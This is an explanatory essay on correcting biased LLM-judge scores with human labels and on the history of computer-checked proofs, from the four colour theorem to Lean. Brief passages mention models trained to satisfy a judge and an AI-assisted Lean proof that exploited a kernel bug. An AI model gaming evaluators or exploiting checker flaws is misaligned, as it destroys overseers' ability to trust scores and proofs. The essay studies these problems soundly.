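A developer with 200 human labels could instead have people mark 200 of the system's answers, chosen at random, and not use the judge at all. For a system that is right 40% of the time, this gives an interval of about ±7 points, which is narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to do better. At 90%, it does better only for true scores between 17% and 83%. They report that none of the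 judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. The judge marks every answer, people mark a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample serves as the correction:

corrected score = judge's score on all answers + (people's score − judge's score on the sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 54% of 10,000 answers. On a sample of 200, people accept 39% and the judge accepts 52%. The judge's score on the sample was 13 points too high, so the corrected score is 54 − 13 = 41%. The method works well because people and the judge mark the same sample. If the sample contains unusually many correct answers, both scores go up, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect.

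A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and the result is the score from the human labels alone. The table shows how precise each method would be for the system that is right 40% of the time, with 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| Method | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±9 points |
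| People only | ±7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points |

A more accurate judge helps more. The judge of answers about fire-safety law had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. If those figures are exact, combining this judge with 100 human labels would be as informative as having about 134 human labels alone with the Rogan-Gladen correction, and about 234 with PPI++.

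Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this that wrongly passes an unsafe system no more than, say, 5% of the time. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good responses. It would then flag 30% of responses from a system exactly at the limit. If the judge's error rates are estimated from only 100 human-labelled responses, 25 of them failures, the system passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of 10,000 responses. If the error rates were known exactly, the cut-off would be about 29%. Some safe systems therefore fail because the error rates have to be estimated. The researchers acknowledge that prediction-powered inference would pass more of these systems, but they prefer their method because it shows how the judge errs.

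### When the answers change

Developers would like to label one set of answers and reuse it for every new system. Suppose they calibrate the example judge on the system that is right 40% of the time, then use it on one that is right 90% of the time. The judge reports 84%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 14 points by which the judge overrated the first system and gets 70%, which is much worse than no correction. The Rogan-Gladen formula gets 90%, which is correct, because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

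The formula depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity staying the same, but they can change from one system to the next. Suppose a new system is right 60% of the time and the judge's specificity on its answers is 50% instead of 70%. The judge marks 74% of the answers correct, and the formula, still using a specificity of 70%, lowers this only to 73%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, and Mistral Large judged their answers. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

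| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

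In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded a Gemma lead. This happened because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, even a small mistake in the assumed error rates causes a large mistake in the corrected score. Estimating error rates separately for each model avoided the false certainty, but it required twice as many human labels and gave an interval too wide to be useful.

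PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead in biology, though it overestimated the lead. With such a poor judge, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled sample, so the error probably came from which questions happened to be in that sample.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the J values, before trusting a correction. This reduces the savings from reusing labels, because a developer needs labelled answers from the new system to check whether the old error rates still apply. The check can also miss problems. In maths, the judge's J didn't differ clearly between the two models, but the shared correction still gave a worse result than the raw one.

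PPI++ with fresh labels is the safest choice for a new system. The Rogan-Gladen formula is useful when fresh labels are unavailable and there is good evidence that only the base rate has changed.

### Why high agreement can give the wrong ranking

A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose System A is right 70% of the time and System B 75%. If the judge's only errors are accepting wrong answers from A and rejecting right answers from B, A scores 80% and B scores 65%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, agreement guarantees the right order only if the systems' true scores differ by more than twice the judge's error rate. At 90% agreement, the gap must exceed 20 points. For systems one or two points apart, agreement would have to be above 99%.

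This is the worst case, and a judge's errors rarely differ so much between two similar systems. But judges that mark answers by comparing them with their own tend to underrate systems better than themselves, which pushes rankings in the wrong direction. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge test, as the key for grading a Claude Sonnet model and several imaginary versions of it. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions. Each imaginary version correctly answered some questions that the real model got wrong, and scores fell as the versions improved. When Llama 3 70B provided the key for the ten leading models of July 2024, their order was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

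### At most half the labels

A correction can fix these rankings, but it needs human labels for each system. Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if the judge is right no more often than the system it is judging, no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge marks.

Suppose the system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge correctly grades 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. It rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but it also rejects 90 of the right ones. Half the answers it rejects are therefore right, so the judge is of only limited help in counting the system's mistakes.

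The saving in human labels depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With the best possible correction, each human label is worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, so each human label can be worth at most two. The table applies the formula to a system that is right 90% of the time, assuming that the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers and marks an unlimited number of them.

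| Judge's accuracy | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|
| 80% | 832 |
| 90% | 610 |
| 95% | 395 |
| 98% | 191 |
| 99% | 103 |

If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to eight, so a much more accurate judge can save most of the labels. Such accuracy is realistic when judging is easier than answering, as it is with a good answer key. The limit matters most when a judge without a key marks the newest models, which is when developers most want to avoid paying experts.

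The proof assumes that people label a random sample of the system's own answers, and that the correction uses only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the questions. Choosing the sample more cleverly can help a little. Labels from older systems can also reduce the number of new labels needed, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new system. The main proof covers judges that return only "correct" or "incorrect". Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that return probabilities, but only when the correction method is prediction-powered inference.

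Their experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B and, narrowly, when Llama 3.1 405B judged the smaller Llama 3 70B by returning probabilities. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the saving was always below a factor of two. Those models are obsolete, but the limit is mathematical, so it applies to any current judge that meets the assumptions.

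### Panels of judges

Combining several judges into a panel may correct errors in individual verdicts. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. The panel's error rates depend on its voting rule.

| The panel accepts an answer if | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| at least one judge accepts it | 99.9% | 48.8% |
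| at least two judges accept it | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| all three judges accept it | 72.9% | 0.8% |

A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single judge. The other rules reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other.

These gains shrink if judges make the same mistakes. If half of each judge's false acceptances are on wrong answers that every judge accepts, a majority of three accepts 13% of wrong answers instead of 10%. Adding judges can't bring this below 10%, because every judge accepts the same 10% of wrong answers.

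*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated the decision model Jev's most confident errors 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the rate would have been about 50%.

Many benchmarks now use panels of AI judges. *GPBam* (2026), a test of essays on German public law, takes the median of the marks given by three models from different developers. This limits the effect of one unusually harsh or generous judge, but the median will still be too high if all three are generous.

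### Fourteen judges that accepted too much

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from Singapore, tested panels on a task where judges were far too lenient. The researchers gave 14 language models 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and asked for comments that would help the students fix them. One student, for example, tried to swap two variables by writing "x, y = x, y", and a helpful comment would point out that the right-hand side should be "y, x". All 14 models then judged every model's comments as valid or invalid, without a reference answer. Human experts marked the comments from six of the models, and five of these sets took about 200 hours.

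The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. At rates of 96% and 25%, about 94% of accepted comments would be valid, hardly more than the 92.5% of all comments that were valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. It was still more informative than the typical judge, with a J of 0.37 compared with about 0.2, where J is the share of valid comments accepted minus the share of invalid comments accepted.

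A majority vote didn't correct the judges' leniency. It caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, and about a quarter of them were accepted by all 14 judges. The best panel rejected a comment if at least four judges did, which raised the share caught to 30.9%. It estimated each model's share of valid comments to within 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. Before the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts, the majority vote was off by as much as 14.8 points, because it counted missing verdicts as rejections. The researchers used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so the panel also depended on calibration.

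Their other method corrects the scores instead of the verdicts. With 14 models judging 14 models, there are 196 acceptance rates, and each should follow the bias formula at the start of this section. A program searches for the true scores, sensitivities and specificities that best fit all 196, while keeping them close to the known values for models whose answers people have marked. With no human labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. With five marked models, the estimate for the remaining one was off by at most 1.2 points.

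The figure of 1.2 is less impressive than it looks. Calibrating on five models leaves only one to test, so 1.2 is an average over six tests of one model each, whereas the panel's 2.8 is the largest error among six models. The models' true scores were also similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4%. Using the average of the other five models to predict each model's score, without any judge, would have been off by about 2.3 points on average. The correction did better than that, but it hasn't yet been tested on a new model that is much better or worse than the ones used to calibrate it.

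### Flags that need a unanimous vote

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, revised a set of judges that had flagged too many responses. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the 21 judges, each of which checks for one fault, such as false claims, excessive praise or a failure to respond to signs of distress. Staff investigate what the judges flag. On a test set of 2,482 AI responses, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6%) pointed to a real fault. After the revision, they raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were right.

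The company made three changes. It had some judges mark each response several times and flag it only if every run found the fault. It switched some judges to a different model. It also rewrote the marking rules to flag only clear and serious faults. For example, the old rule on excessive praise flagged any response with three compliments close together, even if the response also corrected the student's work. The new rule requires at least five compliments, and the praise must crowd out the teaching.

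Most of the improvement seems to have come from the rewritten rules. When the company tested repeated runs by themselves on three judges, requiring three votes instead of one cut flags by only about 40%. If each run had erred independently, almost all the false flags would have disappeared, so the model was mostly repeating its own mistakes. Five of the final judges use a single run. One of them, which checks whether the language suits the student's age, went from flagging 11% of responses to flagging none.

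Stricter conditions for a flag can also make judges miss real faults. To check for this, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 responses with obvious faults, and the revised judges caught all of them. They acknowledge that this doesn't show how many subtler faults the judges miss. They also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 responses they used to report the results, so precision may be lower on new responses.

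A calibration can also become outdated quickly. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the team's judge of factual accuracy, the share of responses that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to spend time establishing that the responses hadn't become worse. Any correction based on the old model's error rates would have been useless.

### Passing doubtful answers to people

A judge can also leave doubtful answers to people, as in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. This works only if its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven open models that graded students' answers to science questions. They measured confidence in three ways: by asking the model to rate it from 1 to 10, by counting how many of five runs agreed, and by taking the probability the model assigned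 to its verdict.

Asking the model how confident it was worked best. On average, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for agreement between runs and 24 for the model's internal probability. Measuring agreement also took five times as much computation. All five runs gave the same verdict 89.5% of the time, but the models judged only about 70–78% of the answers correctly, so unanimous agreement was weak evidence that a verdict was right.

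Even the best measure was only a weak guide. The models' confidence was rarely low, and 86% of the stated ratings and internal probabilities were above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a school accepted errors in 5% of the automatic marks, the best-performing models could mark only about 11–20% of the answers, and people would have to mark the rest. Even with a limit of 10% errors, the larger models could mark less than 4% of long chemistry answers on average.

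More accurate judges should be able to mark a larger share, and this test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The human labels may also be part of the problem. If people disagree on more than 5% of the answers, it could be hard for even an excellent judge to meet a 5% limit.

Passing doubtful answers to another model mainly saves money and does little for accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used Jev for confident verdicts and a language model for the rest. Even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. It saved money because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

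Dorner and colleagues warn that leaving out doubtful answers can distort a comparison between systems if a judge's tendency to abstain depends on how well a system performs. For example, a system whose hardest answers go unmarked would look better than it is. People can avoid this problem by marking the doubtful answers themselves and counting the results. To find errors the judge makes with confidence, they also need to mark a random sample of the answers it was sure about.

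## What did mathematicians learn from proofs that only a computer had checked?

To measure or correct a judge's errors, people have to mark some of the answers themselves. In 1976, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof of the four colour theorem even though nobody could check one of its two parts by hand. The theorem is that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie had raised the question in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem at the University of Illinois, using 1,200 hours of computer time.

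### What people proved and what the program checked

The basic idea dates from 1879, when Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that turned out to be wrong. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Merge one of its countries into a neighbour, and four colours are enough for the smaller map. Now put the country back. If it has only three neighbours, they use at most three colours, so the fourth is free. The map didn't need five colours after all, so the smallest five-colour map cannot contain a country with three neighbours.

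If a country has four neighbours, they may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Kempe followed the chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it frees red for the middle country. If the chain does reach it, the chain separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow on the green neighbour's side frees green. For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps at once and overlooked that one swap can break the chain the other depends on. Percy Heawood found the gap eleven years later.

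Kempe had correctly shown that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours, so this was the only case left. Appel and Haken dealt with it by looking at larger groups of countries, called configurations. They needed a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one, and none can occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. They recount that their final list had 1,482 configurations.

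They proved by hand that every map contains a configuration from the list. Each country gets a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, and the total is always 12. Fixed rules then move charge between countries without changing the total, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge. The list includes every local arrangement that can leave a country with positive charge, so every map must contain at least one of them.

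In a simple version, each country with five neighbours starts with a charge of 1 and gives 1/5 to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours. It keeps some charge only if it borders a country with five or six neighbours. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six neighbours give it charge, and two of those six must border each other. A country with eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, so it stays negative. Every map whose countries all have at least five neighbours must therefore contain a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six. Kempe's method fails for both pairs, so Appel and Haken needed more than 300 rules, and they analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand.

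The computer did the other part, showing that no configuration on the list can occur in the smallest five-colour map. A configuration that passes this test is called "reducible". The countries around it form a ring. In the simplest version of the test, a program takes each colouring of the ring and looks for a way to extend it to the countries inside, if necessary after swapping colours in the rest of the map, as Kempe did.

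In 1913, George Birkhoff checked by hand a group of four countries surrounded by a ring of six. A ring of six has 31 colourings, counting those that differ only in the names of the colours as one. The largest rings in Appel and Haken's proof had 14 countries and 199,291 colourings. Richard Lipton's blog post *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) calls checking even one configuration a seemingly "impossible task for a human", which is fair for rings of 14.

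If the program is written correctly, it can wrongly reject a reducible configuration but can't wrongly accept an irreducible one. A configuration is certainly reducible if the program finds a way to deal with every colouring, but if it doesn't, another method might still work. Appel and Haken could replace a rejected configuration with others.

### How later proofs answered the doubts

The journal's referees checked the hand analysis using Appel and Haken's notes and checked the computer's part by running an independent program. Many mathematicians were still uneasy. In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) gave two reasons. Nobody could verify the computer's part by hand, and the part meant for hand-checking was so complicated that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. The second problem disturbed them more.

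Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, soon gave up, and spent a year making their own by the same general approach. It had 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving "charge", a number assigned to each region, around the map. They wrote out the argument that every map contains one of the configurations in a form that a computer could check in a few minutes and a person in a few months. They still needed a computer to show that no configuration could appear in a smallest counterexample, but the main calculation for a configuration surrounded by a ring of 14 regions normally took less than a minute on a 1990s workstation. They published their programs and data so that others could repeat the work.

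Anyone who wanted to be sure of the proof still had to establish that the programs did what it required. Gonthier removed that step in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* (2005) by writing the entire argument in a form that the proof assistant Coq could check, including a proof that the case-checking programs were correct. The computer scientist John McCarthy had asked for something similar in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), arguing that a more convincing proof needed more use of the computer.

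Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem has about 60,000 lines, but a reader who wants to know what it establishes needs to read only about 200 of them, which define real numbers, maps and colourings. The proof assistant Coq checks the rest. The result still depends on Coq, a compiler, an operating system and a processor working correctly. Gonthier answers that none of these was built for this theorem and that other users test them constantly.

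None of this work explains why four colours are enough. John D. Cook observes in his 2026 blog post *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that everyone accepts the theorem, but there is still no proof that a person could read to understand why it is true.

### Kepler's oranges

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They reduced the problem from infinitely many balls to the few that surround a central one. They then used a program to list every pattern a counterexample could have, and ruled out each pattern with further calculations.

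Hales, Harrison and colleagues report in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that Hales's share of the code alone ran to more than 50,000 lines. Ferguson wrote another 137,000 lines for many of the same calculations. The 1997 proof of the four colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines of code.

The referees ran a seminar on the proof for three years. They checked many individual claims and found every one essentially correct, so they were 99% certain of the proof but could not vouch for all of it. Spot checks work well for estimating a benchmark score, where a few bad cases make little difference, but in a proof like this one, a single pattern wrongly ruled out could be a real counterexample. The full proof appeared in 2006 without the referees' complete certification.

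Hales had already started a project called Flyspeck in 2003 to have proof assistants check the whole proof. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) describes the formal proof, which a team of about twenty completed on 10 August 2014. The proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle checked both the written argument and the calculations. Checking one set of nearly a thousand inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

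While preparing for this, the team found a gap in the published proof. Hales had assumed that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons, and justifying that took about thirteen pages. The gap was in the part written for people to read. Kempe's error was also in a human argument, and people found several small errors in Appel and Haken's hand analysis.

This doesn't show that the original programs were free of bugs. Robertson and colleagues wrote new programs instead of auditing the old ones, Gonthier formalised their version, and the Flyspeck team largely rewrote Hales's code, so a harmless bug in the 1976 or 1998 programs could have gone unnoticed. But the errors that came to light suggest that mathematicians who worried mainly about the computer should have worried more about the part of the proof done by hand.

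The Flyspeck team still had to rely on people in a few places. They thought any remaining error was most likely to be in one statement that someone had translated by hand from Isabelle to HOL Light. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement matches Kepler's conjecture.

### Is running a program an experiment?

Philosophers took up the four colour theorem almost at once. They usually hold that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning that it rests on reasoning rather than observation. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was no longer always true. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) reconstructs his argument. Nobody can survey the whole proof, so anyone who believes the theorem must also believe that "carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims". That is a claim about how well equipment works, which people can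 only learn from experience, so knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, like knowledge gained from an experiment.

The referees' behaviour fits this description well, since they ran an independent program, much as a laboratory might repeat a surprising measurement with different equipment. When Hales announced his proof, the mathematician Robert Connelly suggested in American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing* that checking it might be more like replicating an experiment than reading it line by line.

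Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that none of this was new, because a mathematician who does a long calculation by hand also relies on assumptions that have to be justified by experience, such as that people do arithmetic carefully. They accepted most of Tymoczko's argument but applied it to much of traditional mathematics too. Appel and Haken argued that when a proof involves long routine calculations, checking a program is probably more efficient than checking the same work done by hand.

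### Does belief come from a community?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, asked why anyone believes a theorem, and they thought formal logic had little to do with it. A mathematician with a new proof tries it out on colleagues, then circulates a draft, then submits it to referees. If the result survives, readers restate it in their own terms, find other proofs, generalise it and use it elsewhere. Mathematicians become more confident in the result through all this activity, which is also how they find errors.

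One of their examples involves two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. Both proofs consisted largely of calculation. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. Opinion shifted only when a third group produced another proof that agreed with the Americans.

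De Millo and colleagues criticised program verification, the use of long formal proofs to show that software works correctly. They argued that nobody reads such proofs for pleasure, tells a colleague about them or generalises them, so people can believe them only "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They concluded that verification was bound to fail.

Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied in a *Letter to the Editor*. He thought some of their observations were excellent but objected that they had framed the debate as a choice between ignoring verification altogether and believing its most naive supporters. The later history of the four colour theorem supports Lamport. Mathematicians could not talk through the details of 1,482 reductions, but they reran them, wrote independent programs, shortened the list to 633 and published the code. This was also a social process,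 in which people shared programs and logs as well as ideas.

Fukui (2026) thinks De Millo and colleagues were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the process would lead. The best evidence is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026. The community certified it within about a day by rerunning it, before anyone had written the argument out for human readers. Granville (2023), in *Accepted Proofs*, is closer to the 1979 paper and asks whether culture is an unavoidable part of accepting a proof, however automatic the checking. Culture clearly plays some part, since people choose the axioms and decide whether a formal statement captures the question they meant to ask. But those decisions concern only about 200 lines of Gonthier's proof, which people can discuss in the ordinary way.

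### Relying on a source without testing it first

Tyler Burge answered Tymoczko more directly in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember having proved a lemma that morning and carry on, without testing whether human memory is reliable or writing "I remember proving this" as a step in the paper. The belief in the lemma rests on the reasoning that the mathematician remembers.

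Burge's principle, which Duede and Davey quote, is that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed". Memory is such a resource, and so is eyesight when someone uses it to read a proof. A thermometer isn't, because it supplies a new fact about the world and doesn't carry out anyone's reasoning. Burge grouped Appel and Haken's program with memory, since it carried out the steps they would have taken themselves. They were entitled to rely on it without first proving computers reliable, and their knowledge of the theorem was a priori. They would have lost this entitlement if they had learned that the machine was faulty.

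The comparison with memory is weaker than it looks. We have to trust memory because nobody can reason without it, but a mathematician who doubts a program can wait, read the code or ask someone to write another one. People also had specific reasons for doubt in 1976, because programmers often make mistakes and the four colour problem had a long history of false proofs. Burge's principle applies only when "other things" are equal, and for many mathematicians they were not. The independent program and the later proofs gave them grounds for trusting the result that the principle alone could not provide.

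Duede and Davey accept that engineers must test a computer before anyone relies on it, but argue that the tests only establish that it can carry out a person's reasoning. Once it can, they say, belief in the theorem rests on that reasoning. Tymoczko could reply that the tests are still part of why anyone believes the theorem. The two sides disagree about how to classify what Appel and Haken learned, but agree on nearly everything they should have done.

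### Why the argument does not carry over to neural networks

The classification matters more when the machine is a neural network, because Burge's argument depends on the program doing what its users would have done. Duede and Davey call a program mathematically transparent if its users know what procedure it follows and can see how the code carries it out. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which case their program was working on and which step it had reached.

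Duede and Davey write that the program checked whether each of 1,834 graphs could be coloured with four colours, but it actually tested whether configurations were reducible. Colouring such small graphs is easy and wouldn't have proved the theorem. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, because the reducibility test is also a procedure that people devised and understood.

Duede and Davey then imagine replacing the program with a neural network that has never misclassified a graph. Anyone can inspect the numbers inside the network, but nobody can say what procedure they implement. If the network approves every case, the mathematicians have strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem, just as a long run of correct weather forecasts gives grounds for believing the next one. But they don't have a proof, because nobody can say that the network has done their reasoning for them. The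 same applies to language models. The comparison comes from Burge, who discussed a mathematical genius with a superb record whose explanations nobody can follow.

People can check what an opaque system finds without understanding how it found it. In one example, a language model helped find a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, three positions wide in each direction, with no three points in a line. The previous record was 496. Any two points determine the third on their line, so a short program can check all 130,816 pairs to confirm that the third point is never in the set.

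One of Appel and Haken's early programs searched for good ways to move charge around a map. By 1975 it was combining the tricks they had programmed into it in ways that "began to surprise us". They couldn't predict its output, but this did no harm because they had designed the output to be easy for people to check. They eventually discarded the program because it was too hard to modify, and did that part of the work by hand.

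Duede and Davey propose requiring language models to write their proofs in a formal language, so that a transparent proof checker can confirm that each step follows by an accepted rule. People understand the checker even if they understand neither the model nor the proof, which may be too long to read. They can therefore rely on the checker as Appel and Haken relied on their program.

This helps only if someone can write the answer as a formal proof. A language-model judge that reads an ordinary proof and returns "correct" is as opaque as the model that wrote it. If the judge explains its verdict, the explanation may not show how it reached that verdict, but a person can sometimes still use it. When the judge rejects a proof and points to a false step, a mathematician can check that step, whereas an acceptance doesn't single out anything to check. The twelve clean reports on the flawed draft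 about the Manin constant were acceptances of this kind.

Transparency also depends on who is looking. Appel and Haken understood their program, but most people who believe the four colour theorem have never read it. They rely on the word of those who have, so their belief still depends on the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, even when the checker is fully transparent.

### Trusting a track record

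Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended opaque programs, with computer simulations in mind, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a result is justified if it comes from a process that gives true results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the steps. The evidence they accept for reliability includes tests against known results, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

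Of the answers that the fire-safety judge accepted, 98.6% were correct, so a reliabilist can reasonably say that its approval justifies believing an answer. Duede and Davey's demand for a priori knowledge is irrelevant here, because nobody has a priori knowledge of Korean fire regulations.

Burge's principle doesn't justify trusting this judge, though. It lets people rely on a source until they have reason to doubt it, and a known error rate is a reason for doubt. The case for trusting the judge then depends entirely on how good its record is and whether that record applies to the next answer.

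The judge's record may not apply to a different set of answers. The 98.6% came from a set in which most answers were correct. It would fall to about a fifth if only 1% were correct, making the same judge a poor guide. Reliabilists therefore have to decide which class of cases reliability refers to, which philosophers call the generality problem. The choice matters in practice for language-model judges because their error rates also change when a stronger model writes the answers or when a developer trains a model to satisfy the judge.

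Suppose Duede and Davey's imaginary network labels thousands of test configurations without an error, and then declares all 1,482 configurations in Appel and Haken's list reducible. The proof works only if every one of those verdicts is right. Duede and Davey don't calculate the risk that at least one is wrong, but the table shows how large it could be, using the highest error rate compatible with the perfect test record at 95% confidence and assuming independent errors.

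| Test configurations, all labelled correctly | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of at least one error in 1,482 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.4% |

These are upper limits, and the real risk could be much smaller. But even if the network made no errors on 10,000 cases, which would be extraordinary for any judge, the chance that the proof is wrong could still be as high as one in three. The same network would be easily accurate enough to score a benchmark, because an error rate of 0.03% would hardly change the result.

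By contrast, a correct proof checker's reliability doesn't depend on a sample. If it accepts only valid steps, it will reject every false proof, even one designed to deceive it. People expect this because they understand its procedure, and no practical number of tests could give them the same assurance.

However, our confidence that a particular checker is correct depends partly on its track record. Gonthier makes a reliabilist argument when he defends relying on the processor, the compiler and Coq because people test them on so many other jobs. Hales and colleagues likewise point to the close scrutiny that experts have given the few hundred lines at the core of HOL Light. In practice, mathematicians use understanding to rule out errors in the procedure and experience to rule out faults in the machine that runs it. People who use a language-model judge have to rely on experience for both.

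## How far can a proof checker itself be trusted?

People who rely on a proof assistant need not trust all of it, because only a small part, the kernel, determines whether a proof is valid. In Lean, the proof assistant used for the best-known formal proofs of 2026, people or AI models write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Other parts of Lean fill in routine details and pass the kernel a complete proof that gives the rule for each step. If those parts make a mistake, the kernel should reject the result.

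A grader reading the olympiad proof that works only if the roots r and s differ can easily fail to notice if it doesn't show that they do. In Lean, the step from (r − s)b = 0 to b = 0 needs a proof that r − s is not zero as an input, so the whole proof fails without it.

Lean lets an author skip parts of a proof by declaring any statement to be an axiom or by marking a gap with the word "sorry". But one command prints every axiom a theorem depends on, and gaps show up in the list. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, accepts only Lean's three standard axioms.

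Lean can also export the finished proof as a file, which other people can check with their own programs. One of these is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, while Lean's official kernel is in C++. If two proof checkers disagree, programmers can find the step where they differ and work out which program is wrong. A language-model judge produces nothing that can be checked this way. Someone who doubts its verdict of "correct" can ask another judge, but that judge may make the same mistake, and if the two disagree, their verdicts don't show which one is right.

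### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no gaps marked "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound system can prove. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of "False" can be made to accept a proof of anything. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, and Lean's release notes (2026) date the corrected version to the same day.

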